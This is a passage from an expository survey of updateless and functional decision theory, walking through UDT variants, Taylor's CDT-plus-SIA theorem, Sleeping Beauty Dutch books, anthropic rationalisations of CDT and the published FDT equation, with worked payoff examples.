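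Even agents with the same preferences can fail to coordinate if they see the payoffs slightly differently. In *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, two players each choose X or Y. They get 1 each if both choose X, some amount u each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ. They can agree on a plan in advance, but each then sees only a slightly inaccurate measurement of u. The obvious plan is to choose Y if the measurement is at least 1.

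Suppose u is exactly 1 and the measurements are equally likely to be too high or too low. The players then choose different letters half the time, so they average 0.5 instead of 1, however small the errors are. The post proves that no plan avoids this problem for every value of u if the players choose independently. A random number that both can see solves it, because they can use it to switch from X to Y together.

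This problem is less serious for UDT 1.1 than it may seem. According to the post, players with a prior over u don't need randomness, because they can pick a plan that is unlikely to go wrong under that prior. Shared randomness matters if an opponent chooses u to hurt the players, or if the players can't model their surroundings well enough to avoid near-ties.

### The cost of searching every policy

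UDT 1.1 also takes an enormous amount of computation to run. An agent who will receive ten yes-or-no observations before she acts could see 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences. If she has two possible acts, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. One more observation squares this number. UDT 1.0 compares only two acts, although it still has to work out what would follow from each.

No shortcut works in general, because for any policy, someone could devise a world that rewards the agent only if she follows it exactly in every situation she might have faced. An agent who took such worlds seriously would have to check every policy. She might also follow one strange policy forever, because no observation could convince her that departing from it was safe.

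*UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, proposes a version between 1.0 and 1.1 that could run on a computer with limited resources. The agent chooses one act at a time, as in UDT 1.0, but uses an estimate of her whole policy to choose it. She gives up the guarantee of finding the best policy and tries to reach a fairly good one by small improvements.

The series starts with worlds in which an act's effect on the chance of any later observation doesn't depend on what the agent does elsewhere. These worlds take far fewer numbers to describe, but choosing acts separately can still go wrong because utility may depend on how the acts combine.

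A small example shows how the proposal deals with this. An agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the chance that it is prepared equals her own probability of fighting, p. Her expected utility is:

0.5 × (1 − p) + p × (1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it is 9/16. The agent estimates how likely she is to fight and asks whether fighting slightly more often would help, without solving for the best p. It would help if her estimate is below 1/4, so she fights in that case and takes the safe reward if her estimate is above 1/4. If she predicts herself well, her estimate should settle near 1/4, and she should fight about a quarter of the time.

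With several decisions, this method moves towards a policy that no small change would improve. In Dai's game, if both copies suspected that copy 1 leaned towards A, that would be enough to push copy 2 towards B, which would give copy 1 a reason to choose A. But with the red and green buttons, an agent who expects to press red has no reason to press green slightly more often, so she can still get stuck with $5.

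The series also questions whether an agent could ever plan for everything. She can decide in advance how to respond to what she sees, but choosing a good plan first requires long calculations, and she can't have planned for all their results. She therefore has to combine her earlier plans with conclusions she hadn't reached when she made them.

*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea (4/10)* sets out whose beliefs should count for which effects of an act:

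| Effect of the act | Beliefs the agent uses |
|---|---|
| On the future | Her current beliefs |
| On the past, through someone who predicted her | Those of the past self who expected the decision to affect her |
| On other ways things might have gone | Those of her latest self who didn't yet know which way they would go |

In counterfactual mugging, the last row would mean using her beliefs from just before she learned how the coin had landed. The rule also corrects for cases where her earlier self expected her later self to misjudge things, because early commitments can have effects of their own. The effects on the future can outweigh all of this if they turn out to be much more important than her earlier self expected.

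The proposal is unfinished. Diffractor promised an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts, but only five had appeared by December 2025. Its proof of optimality needs strong assumptions. It also doesn't yet work with the obvious candidate for supplying the agent's beliefs, a logical inductor, which is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

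Demski and colleagues also prefer UDT 1.0 as a starting point, despite its trouble with the buttons. They want to know when an agent will not want to modify her own decision procedure. If utility depends only on how the agent behaves, it is easy to prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself, because any policy that involves self-modification has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without it.

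They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every choice in one calculation at the start, so there is no later self to trust. They also think nobody could build a powerful agent this way, since real agents have to think again when they meet a new situation. An agent running UDT 1.0, by contrast, has to trust choices she can't yet predict.

The proofs for UDT 1.0 need further assumptions. The simplest proof assumes that if another policy is at least as good as an agent's own, each act in that policy also looks at least as good to her when she considers it separately. An agent who expects to press red twice violates this assumption, because pressing green twice is better but each green press looks worse on its own, and she would choose to rewrite herself to run UDT 1.1.

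In a more elaborate proof, the agent can reason that her later choices will follow UDT 1.0 even though she doesn't know what they will be. The proof still rules out certain coordination problems and allows each modification to change her response to only one observation. It also assumes that she can judge how good her best choice will be before she has found it, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

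## 2010 to 2024: when updating and not updating agree

An agent running UDT 1.1 compares every policy before she observes anything. An updateful agent has an easier job because she only has to find a good act for her current situation, so it is useful to know when her method gives the same answer.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that when the two methods disagree, the agent who selects policies does better. A list of what an updateful agent would do after each possible observation is itself a policy, so an agent who compares all policies can follow it if nothing beats it. But an updateful agent can't always do what the policy selector does. In counterfactual mugging, for instance, she won't pay once she has seen tails and is sure that she isn't a simulation.

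"Better" here means better ex ante, a standard that someone who refuses to pay rejects. The argument also fails if someone fines agents for not updating, because they would still be fined if they copied an updateful agent's acts.

### One term for each observation

Three conditions together guarantee that the methods agree:

1. The chance of each observation is the same whichever policy the agent follows.
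2. She never receives the same observation twice in one history.
3. What follows an observation depends on her act at that observation, and not on what she does or would do at any other.

Let P(x) be the prior probability of observation x, and let V(x, a) be the utility she expects from what follows x if she does a. The ex ante expected utility of a policy π is then:

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) × V(x, π(x))

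The first condition makes P(x) a fixed weight. The other two ensure that her act at x appears in only one term of the sum. She can therefore find the best policy by maximizing each term separately.

An updateful agent who has seen x picks the act with the highest V(x, a), and an updateless agent picks the one with the highest P(x) × V(x, a). P(x) is the same for every act, so both agents pick the same act whenever P(x) is positive. If P(x) is zero, every act ties for the updateless agent, so the two can differ. UDT 1.0 gives the same answer as UDT 1.1 here, because the other terms stay the same while the agent compares acts for x.

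In the umbrella example, the 30% chance of rain is a weight of this kind.

The proof only covers agents who interpret "if" in the same way, so followers of CDT and TDT still disagree about Newcomb's problem.

Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, describes a related theorem from the statistician L. J. Savage's decision theory. Judged by the prior, an informed decision is never worse than an uninformed one. Someone who has to decide about the umbrella without looking outside can get at most 8.0, by always taking it. If she looks first, she gets 9.4, whether she updates on the weather or follows a policy she chose in advance.

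### Drawing balls from an urn

Dai gave an example of this agreement in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An urn contains five red and five white balls, and a program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the program gives the agent's algorithm the record of earlier draws, and the algorithm returns a probability q that the next ball is red. The agent scores log₂ q if the ball is red and log₂(1 − q) if it is white. These scores are never positive, and confident mistakes score lowest.

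All three conditions hold. The predictions don't affect the draws, and no record occurs twice because each draw makes it longer. A run contains ten predictions, but the total score is the sum of a separate score for each, so the formula still works if V(x, q) stands for the expected score on the next draw.

Suppose the first two balls are red. An updateful agent conditions on this, works out that three of the remaining eight balls are red, and looks for the q that maximises:

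3/8 × log₂ q + 5/8 × log₂(1 − q)

The answer is q = 3/8, which gives about −0.954. Answering 1/2 would give −1, so 3/8 is better by about 0.046.

An updateless agent considers what her algorithm should return for the input "red, red". The prior chance of this record is 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9, so she multiplies the whole expression by 2/9. This reduces the advantage of 3/8 over 1/2 to about 0.010, but she returns the same answer.

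In general, the best prediction is the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. Dai prints a run in which an agent following this rule scores −7.98. The agent would get the same total for any order of the balls, because the probabilities it gives to the colours that come up always multiply to 1/252, the prior chance of each order of colours. Always answering 1/2 would score −10.

Dai suggests two ways for the algorithm to find these predictions. It can deduce the formula, or it can generate many random mappings from records to predictions and look for one with a high average score. The second method involves no updating, but its predictions approach those a Bayesian would make.

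### How each condition can fail

In counterfactual mugging, the agent's act after tails also determines how much she receives after heads, which violates the third condition. An updateful agent who sees tails rescales the tails term, but she also discards a heads term that depends on the same act.

Dai's problem with the two numbered copies also violates this condition, but both acts belong to the same history and the payoff depends on how they combine. A copy who learns her number rules out nothing that matters, so the difficulty comes from choosing the two acts separately rather than from updating.

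Soares and Fallenstein describe a case of blackmail in which what an AI observes depends on its policy. A researcher who can predict the AI perfectly has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once he has released the virus, the AI can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He is cautious, so he releases the virus and sends his demand only if he is sure that the AI will pay.

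| Policy after a demand | Chance of a demand | Ex ante result | Result given a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | −$100 million | −$100 million |
| Refuse | 0 | $0 | −$150 million |

If the AI takes the demand as given, it compares the figures in the last column and pays. The probability of a demand is 1 if the AI's policy is to pay and 0 if its policy is to refuse, but updating on the demand sets both probabilities to 1. An AI that compares policies refuses and never receives a demand. A TDT agent should also refuse, for the same reason that it pays in Parfit's hitchhiker.

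Being informed does harm in this case too. If the AI couldn't read the researcher's messages, he would have no reason to release the virus.

**Repeated observations.** The absent-minded driver sees the same thing at both exits, so his probability of continuing, p, applies twice in one history. His expected payoff, 4p − 3p², includes p², so it isn't a sum of terms in which each choice appears once.

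### What a forgetful agent can still do

Jessica Taylor's *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016) proves that even when an updateful agent faces the same decision repeatedly, she can treat the best policy as rational each time she acts, provided that she counts her instances as SIA does.

In a *memoryless Cartesian environment*, the agent receives an observation in each state and acts, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the act. Eventually it reaches a terminal state, which has a utility. The agent remembers nothing, so her policy can use only her current observation, though it may randomise. "Cartesian" refers to the sharp boundary between her and the environment.

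Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging fit this description if the predictor runs a copy of the agent. The copy's situation is then another state in which she makes the same observation.

Two quantities describe an agent who is following some policy:

- F(s) is the number of times she expects to visit state s.
- Q(s, a) is her expected utility if she does a on this one visit to s and follows her policy on every other visit to any state.

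After observing x, she gives each act the score:

Score(a) = Σₛ F(s) × Q(s, a)

The sum covers the states in which she would observe x. The weights F(s) are her SIA credences before normalization, which wouldn't affect the comparison. Q follows CDT because it changes one act and holds the others fixed. A policy is consistent with CDT plus SIA if, after every observation, it uses only acts with the highest score.

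Taylor proves that every ex ante optimal policy passes this test. The argument considers a small change to a policy that fails:

1. Suppose that after x the policy sometimes uses b, although a has a higher score.
2. Move a tiny probability ε from b to a.
3. Each visit to a state s where the agent observes x now gains her ε × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) on average.
4. She expects F(s) such visits, so the total gain is ε times the difference between the two scores. Changing her act on more than one visit in a history adds a correction, but it is proportional to ε² or smaller.
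5. When ε is small enough, the correction can't cancel the gain. The new policy is therefore better, so the old one wasn't optimal.

This is the one-exit test that the standard driver's 2/3 plan passes. Piccione and Rubinstein had already proved the result for forgetful agents, and Taylor added the connection to UDT and predictors.

The same scores apply to the updateful agent who pays Omega because she might be its simulation. If Omega runs the simulation only after heads, being simulated and being real each have F = 1/2. Paying is then worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 more than refusing, the same advantage it has before the coin is tossed.

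### Stable policies that are bad

The converse of Taylor's theorem is false. Change the driver's payoffs so that the first exit is worth 1, the second is worth 0 and passing both is worth 2. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is:

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p²

He should always continue, which is worth 2. But suppose his policy is always to exit. Then when he sees an exit, he is certain that it is the first. If he continues just this once, he expects to exit at the second and get 0, so he prefers to exit now and get 1. This reasoning is consistent with CDT plus SIA, but it gets him only half of what he could have had.

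| Probability of continuing | Expected payoff | Why it passes the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Continuing once would lead to the second exit, worth 0 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | Exiting and continuing have equal scores |
| 1 | 2 | Exiting once would only lower his payoff |

The middle policy is the worst available. It passes because the curve is flat at its lowest point, so a small change in either direction makes no difference to first order.

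An agent running UDT 1.0 avoids this trap. Both exits give her algorithm the same input, so when she supposes that it returns "continue", she supposes this at both exits and gets 2. So UDT 1.0 is more than CDT plus SIA, even without the search over policies that UDT 1.1 adds.

An agent who uses only Taylor's test has no way to choose among the policies that pass it. One commenter on Taylor's post thought that using the UDT policy's highest ex ante utility as a reason to favour it would be circular. The commenter gave other reasons to favour it, including that a UDT agent won't want to rewrite herself or hide from future evidence, and that the approach carries over better to problems where the agent can't randomise. The first reason may not persuade someone who accepts that a rational agent can wish she were different, as Joyce's Rachel does.

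### Changing every matching act at once

In a comment on Taylor's post, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld derived a parallel result for EDT plus SSA. This agent treats her act as evidence about every instance that makes the same observation, so when she considers doing a after observing x, she supposes that all of them do a and that her responses to other observations stay the same.

If she observes x n times in a history, SSA splits that history's probability equally among the n instances. She then credits each instance with the history's whole utility, so the history counts n × 1/n = 1 time in the sum.

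She has also ruled out histories in which x never occurs, so she has to divide by the probability that x occurs at least once. What she would do on seeing x cannot affect whether it occurs at least once, so the divisor is the same for every act, and so is the contribution of the histories she left out. Her ranking of acts therefore matches the ex ante ranking of the policies that result.

If only one observation is possible, this rule finds the best policy directly. For example, the driver with payoffs 1, 0 and 2 maximises 1 − p + 2p², so the driver always continues. If several observations are possible, more than one policy can satisfy the rule, and some may not be optimal.

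*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) states that every ex ante optimal policy is stable under EDT plus SSA, and that every policy stable under EDT plus SSA is also stable under CDT plus SIA. The converse of each claim is false.

One of their games separates all three. After one observation, which can occur twice, the agent chooses L, C or R. After a different observation, she chooses X or Y. Her expected utility is 5 × P(L) × P(R) × P(X) + P(R) × P(Y).

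| Policy | Expected utility | Stable under CDT plus SIA? | Stable under EDT plus SSA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always C, always X | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always R, always Y | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| L or R with equal chance, always X | 1.25 | Yes | Yes |

She can improve on the first policy only by departing from C twice in one history, and an agent using CDT considers only one departure at a time. An agent using EDT plus SSA changes both choices and finds the better mixture. She can improve on the second policy only by changing her responses to both observations together, which neither rule allows.

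If no observation can repeat within a history, the two rules accept the same policies. Both can still accept a bad policy, such as pressing red twice in the game with the red and green buttons, where the agent knows which turn it is.

The weaker tests have a practical advantage. Tewolde and colleagues show that finding an ex ante optimal policy is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every game. The policies consistent with CDT plus SIA are the points that satisfy the usual slope conditions for a maximum, so an agent can look for one by making repeated small improvements.

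### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Rachael Briggs had found the same pairing of decision theories and credences in 2010, while studying bets on the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the version used here, Beauty wakes once after heads and twice after tails. Conitzer (2015) reviews the argument in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one, although together they guarantee her a loss.

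The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock had designed one for halfers in 2004. On Sunday, Beauty can take a bet that wins 15 on tails and loses 15 on heads. At every waking, she can take one that wins 10 on heads and loses 10 on tails. If she accepts them all, she loses 5 on heads (10 − 15) and 5 on tails (15 − 20). The Sunday bet is fair, so what matters is how she values the waking bet:

| | CDT: the bet affects this waking only | EDT: she bets the same way at every waking |
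|---|---|---|
| Thirder (SIA) | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10 = −3.33 | 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 20 = −10 |
| Halfer (SSA) | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 | 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT is indifferent, so a tiny bonus would persuade her to accept. The others refuse. Before the experiment, the expected value of always accepting the waking bet is −5, which is also what the halfer who follows EDT calculates. The thirder who follows CDT calculates that loss divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings.

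A thirder who follows EDT double counts, as the driver does when he combines SIA with choosing for both exits. Bets in the other direction can exploit this. Suppose the Sunday bet wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, and each waking bet loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. She values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−20) + 2/3 × 10 = 0, so she again accepts for a tiny bonus and loses 5 however the coin lands.

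Briggs proved that thirders who follow CDT and halfers who follow EDT are safe from Dutch books. Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking. He removes that assumption and finds a Dutch book against followers of EDT, whether halfers or thirders.

In his version, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a ticket that returns 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Each time she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a ticket that returns 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

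| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Sunday bet | Waking bets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | White | −20 | +9 + 9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

The Sunday bet has an expected gain of 1, so everyone considers it good. If she then wakes in a white room, she rules out the last row and gives each of the other three a credence of 1/3. Halfers and thirders agree on this because each of the remaining histories contains exactly one white room.

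If she follows CDT, the waking bet is worth 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 24 = −2, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, accepting now is strong evidence that she would also accept in a black room, where the problem is the same except for the colour. She therefore values the bet at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4. She accepts it whichever colour the room is, and is certain to lose 2 overall.

She goes wrong because she both recognises the link between the rooms and updates. She counts the gains from accepting in black rooms, but she has ruled out the history in which accepting in one loses 24. An updateless agent can recognise the same link but keeps all four rows, so she values accepting in both colours at 1/2 × 18 − 1/2 × 24 = −3 and refuses.

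Oesterheld acknowledged in the same discussion that his result fails once the agent takes such links into account. His rule avoids the trap only because it holds her response to a black room fixed while she decides about a white one. He suggested that she could instead identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her, including her instances in rooms of the other colour.

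Dai doubted that this agent should discard any histories. He called the step "at best useless busywork" and thought that at worst it prevents coordination between instances with different observations. Without this step, and with realistic beliefs about those other instances, the rule would be close to UDT 1.0. He also noticed that dividing each history's probability among its instances and then adding up the shares achieves nothing. Oesterheld agreed that the division makes no mathematical sense, and said its only purpose was to produce a version of EDT with self-locating credences. Dai seems to be right that the updating makes no difference in these cases, but someone who thinks rational agents must act on their current beliefs has a reason to want it.

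*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfing and argues that CDT isn't suitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. If that is right, Hitchcock's bets don't threaten halfers, but a halfer who relies on EDT instead still needs an answer to Conitzer's bets.

### An agent who may be the prediction

So far, the agent's other instances have been real wakings or explicit copies. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* whether an agent who follows CDT could treat every prediction of her as a situation she might be in.

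In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, suppose an agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real agent or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in it. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

A TDT agent also takes one box, but she puts the advantage of doing so at $999,000, twice the CDT agent's figure. She assumes that a single output determines both the prediction and the act, whereas the CDT agent thinks she controls only one of them.

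A fallible predictor, such as one who is right 75% of the time, can fit the same picture. He might toss a coin. After heads, he decides at random whether to fill the box, and after tails, he simulates the agent. With SIA, she has a 1/3 credence in being the simulation, and one-boxing is better by 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667. Ex ante it is better by $499,000, which is 1.5 times as much because there are an average of 1.5 instances of the agent.

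The predictor may not work like this. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might still identify with the predictor's prediction, because which things she could be should depend only on how those things behave. If something is certain to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself.

To see how far this goes, they describe each predictor or similar agent by a *dependence function*, which gives the probabilities of its acts for every policy the agent might follow. Their results depend on the shape of this function:

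| Dependence function | Result |
|---|---|
| A polynomial in the agent's act probabilities with no negative coefficients | A fixed number of simulations reproduces it exactly, and every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT plus SIA |
| Continuous | Simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes, and some sequence of policies consistent with CDT plus SIA approaches the optimal ones |
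| Differentiable | Suitable self-locating beliefs make every ex ante optimal policy consistent with CDT |
| Discontinuous | In at least one problem, no reasonable self-locating beliefs make the optimal policy consistent with CDT |

Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p and another party cooperates with probability 4p(1 − p), a function that fails the polynomial condition. The other party never cooperates if p is 0 or 1, and always does if p is 1/2. No fixed number of simulations of the agent can produce this. At p = 1/2, every simulation might defect. The other party would then have to defect, as it does when p is 0, so it couldn't be certain to cooperate.

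Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora decides twice, without remembering the first decision when she makes the second, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

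Dorothea can imagine that, on each occasion, Theodora runs three simulations of her and copies the majority with probability 5/6, or does the opposite with probability 1/6. That makes six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so with SIA her credence in being simulated is 6/7. Three policies are then consistent with CDT:

| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Her ex ante expected payoff |
|---|---|
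| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last is her best policy, and the middle one is her worst. As with the driver, thinking she might be simulated makes the best policy stable but doesn't lead her to it.

In the differentiable case, the imagined simulations only have to match how the other party would respond to small changes in the agent's current policy. A different policy might require a different number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues also give a version without explicit simulations, which weights each situation by how strongly the behaviour there responds to her policy. The resulting credences are hard to treat as ordinary beliefs about where she is, because many different sets of weights work equally well and she has to know how everything depends on her policy before she can form them.

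The impossibility result defines "reasonable" with two requirements. First, if an exact copy of the agent has some chance of existing, she must give some credence to being that copy, and must think that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to do it. Second, she must give no credence to being in a situation that has no chance of occurring. If the dependence function is discontinuous, an arbitrarily small change of policy can greatly change what others do, so the argument from small changes no longer applies.

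The positive results also assume that the different parties randomise independently once their policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that this assumption is necessary. The results use an evidential standard of success. If a predictor relies on the agent's DNA, a follower of CDT who plans at any time after her birth will still plan to take both boxes, which is not optimal by that standard.

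When several observations are possible, the agent applies the method to one at a time and holds her responses to the others fixed. The best policy is still stable, but a policy that she could improve only by changing several responses together can be stable too. She may also have to doubt what she sees. If twins in a prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colours, a follower of CDT who is sure of the colour of her own shoes is sure which twin she is, and defects. To cooperate, she has to give some credence to being the other twin, despite the colour she sees on her feet.

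## 2017: functional decision theory as published

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed changing CDT's counterfactuals. Cooper and colleagues later kept those counterfactuals and changed what the agent believes about where she is. FDT doesn't need that change, so its agent can be sure that she is real. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote for philosophers who knew CDT and EDT, and they mention Dai's work and TDT only in a list of similar ideas. Readers have to compare the equations to find out how FDT differs from UDT.

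### The rule

The rule they print is:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value. The function has three inputs:

- P is the agent's probability distribution. It covers ordinary facts and also the outputs of mathematical functions. For example, it has a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, with most of the probability on 7336.
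- G is a graph of what depends on what, with arrows for both causal and logical dependence.
- x is the history of what she has observed.

On the left side of the equation, "FDT(P, G, x)" is the act the agent performs, but inside the *do* operator it is a variable in her model that stands for the function's output on these inputs. The variable's name therefore refers to the model that contains it. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this harmless because she can have a variable for the output without knowing its value.

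She tries each act as the value of this variable and performs the best one, so the printed rule is act-based.

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that could take any logical sentence and return what would follow if it were true. They didn't know how to define one, so they assumed that the agent is given G, just as CDT assumes that she is given a causal graph.

### Where the observation goes

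CDT's formula conditions on the observation OBS = x, while FDT's uses x only to identify the variable the agent sets. If an FDT agent observes y instead of x, she sets the variable for FDT(P, G, y) without changing her probabilities, so the rule is updateless.

The transparent Newcomb problem illustrates this. The agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large one if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

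Let q be the agent's prior probability of taking both boxes if she sees that the large one is empty. She compares two outputs for the input "full":

| Supposed output for "full" | Predictor right (99%) | Predictor wrong (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the large box only | Large box full: $1,000,000 | Large box empty: q × $1,000 | $990,000 + q × $10 |
| Take both | Large box empty: q × $1,000 | Large box full: $1,001,000 | $10,010 + q × $990 |

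She should take both boxes when the large one is empty, so q is 1. Taking only the large box when it is full then has an expected value of $990,010, while taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

Two of the four cases in the table have an empty box, although she sees a full one, so the calculation doesn't condition on what she sees. OBS = full appears next to the intervention in one line of the paper's working, but this must be a slip, because conditioning on it would make taking both boxes worth $1,001,000 and taking one worth $1,000,000. She also chooses only what to do on seeing a full box, and the table represents what she would do on seeing an empty one as a probability, q.

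Suppose a blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay, but he mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Giving in to a threat costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000. An agent who would refuse loses $900 on average, and one who would pay loses $1,000. So an FDT agent refuses, even after she has received the blackmail letter and knows that he has made a mistake about her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000. If his error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay.

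### UDT 1.0 with a graph

For a given observation, the two theories score an option as follows:

UDT 1.0: EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

FDT: EU_x(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)) × U(oⱼ)

| Part of the rule | UDT 1.0 | FDT as printed |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | An output Y for the input X | An act a for the observation history x |
| What the observation does | Specifies the input in the supposition | Specifies which variable she sets |
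| What describes the world | A list of programs | The variables in P and the arrows in G |
| What supplies the probabilities | The mathematical intuition, M | The *do* operator, applied to P and G |
| Where the weights of possible worlds go | In the utility function | In P |

The fourth row matters most. McAllister notes that Dai usually imagines M reading the source code of the world programs, but that the formalism only requires M to return probabilities for what would happen under each output. A graph with a *do* operator can provide those probabilities, so P and G could serve as the mathematical intuition. FDT as published would then be UDT 1.0 with its main gap partly filled.

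Dai wouldn't fill it this way, because he had evidential conditioning in mind. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares mention an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on the output instead of intervening on it. They set it aside because nobody had defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a false logical sentence.

Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, present FDT with almost the same equation and call it a generalisation of earlier proposals. Soares also helped to draft MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announces an early version of the article and names those proposals. It describes FDT as a generalisation of Dai's UDT and a successor to TDT, which "made the mistake of conditioning on observations".

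The remark about TDT fits the equations, since dropping OBS = x lets an FDT agent pay in counterfactual mugging. "Generalisation" fits them less well, because the printed rule narrows UDT 1.0 to one kind of mathematical intuition and lacks the search over policies that Dai added in UDT 1.1. However, Levinstein and Soares say in a note to *Cheating Death in Damascus* that their favoured version of FDT also differs from CDT in a few important ways that the equation doesn't show.

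### The footnote about policies

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a different version of functional decision theory from the one they print. In a footnote, they say that the agent in their preferred formalisation compares policies, which makes a difference "in certain multi-agent dilemmas" but not in any problem in the paper. A later footnote explains that the agent would choose the policy by intervening on a variable for the whole function. They left this out to keep the explanation simple.

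A commenter on *Let’s Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, a LessWrong thread, objected that policies can matter with only one agent. Suppose she will learn whether a number is 0 or 1, each equally likely, and then choose between two acts, A and B. A predictor who knows her source code, but not the number, has estimated the probability that she does A after seeing 0 (p₀) and after seeing 1 (p₁). Her utility depends only on these predictions:

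p₀ − 100 × (p₀ − p₁)²

Always doing A is worth 1, the most she can get. But suppose she expects to do B whatever the number is, which is worth 0. If she switches to A only when the number is 0, she gets −99, and if she switches only when it is 1, she gets −100. An agent who chooses one act at a time can therefore keep doing B and get 0, while an agent who compares policies gets 1.

Soares agreed that the footnote was wrong to mention only multi-agent dilemmas. He still thought policy selection matters only when winning requires something like several instances of the agent coordinating before they see anything. The transparent Newcomb problem doesn't require this, because the agent can work out the right act when she sees a full box without settling what she would do if she saw an empty one.

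### The guard and the inmate

*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, another LessWrong post, argues that FDT as published fails a standard Yudkowsky and Soares had applied to CDT. They had criticised CDT because agents who follow it would choose to stop using it. The post describes a game in which an FDT agent would supposedly want to stop using FDT.

Someone copies a deterministic agent and makes her play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. One of them, chosen at random, is the guard and the other is the inmate. Each learns her own role but can't communicate with the other. The inmate's payoff comes first:

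| | Guard cooperates | Guard defects |
|---|---|---|
| Inmate cooperates | 3, 4 | −5, 6 |
| Inmate defects | 5, −4 | −1, 0 |

According to the post, an FDT agent who learns that she is the guard sets the variable for FDT(P, G, guard). The inmate's act depends on a different variable, FDT(P, G, inmate), which stays fixed, so the guard gains by defecting. She gets 6 instead of 4 if the inmate cooperates, and 0 instead of −4 if the inmate defects. The inmate reasons in the same way, so both defect, and the inmate gets −1 and the guard 0. If both had followed the policy of cooperating in either role, the inmate would have received 3 and the guard 4.

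The post considers whether the graph is missing an arrow. It argues that neither output can depend on the other, because a function can consistently recommend different acts to guards and inmates. Both outputs might depend on some earlier computation, but this wouldn't help, because setting a variable with *do* cuts the arrows that lead into it. Changing the guard's output therefore doesn't affect the earlier computation or, through it, the inmate's output.

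Conditioning doesn't cut those arrows. If the guard treats her own choice as conclusive evidence that the inmate makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 4 to her and defecting is worth 0. In this case, it matters whether the logical "if" is causal or evidential in style.

However, the post's argument is flawed because it assumes that FDT is updateless but has the guard count only the guard's payoff, as if she had updated on her role. Under the printed rule, she should not update on it. Before learning her role, she was equally likely to be either player, and if she had been the inmate, her copy would have been the guard. The output for "guard" therefore affects her in both cases.

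Let r be the probability that the function returns "cooperate" for "inmate". Averaged over the two roles, the two outputs for "guard" are worth:

Cooperate: 1/2 × (4r − 4(1 − r)) + 1/2 × (3r + 5(1 − r)) = 3r + 0.5

Defect: 1/2 × 6r + 1/2 × (−5r − (1 − r)) = r − 0.5

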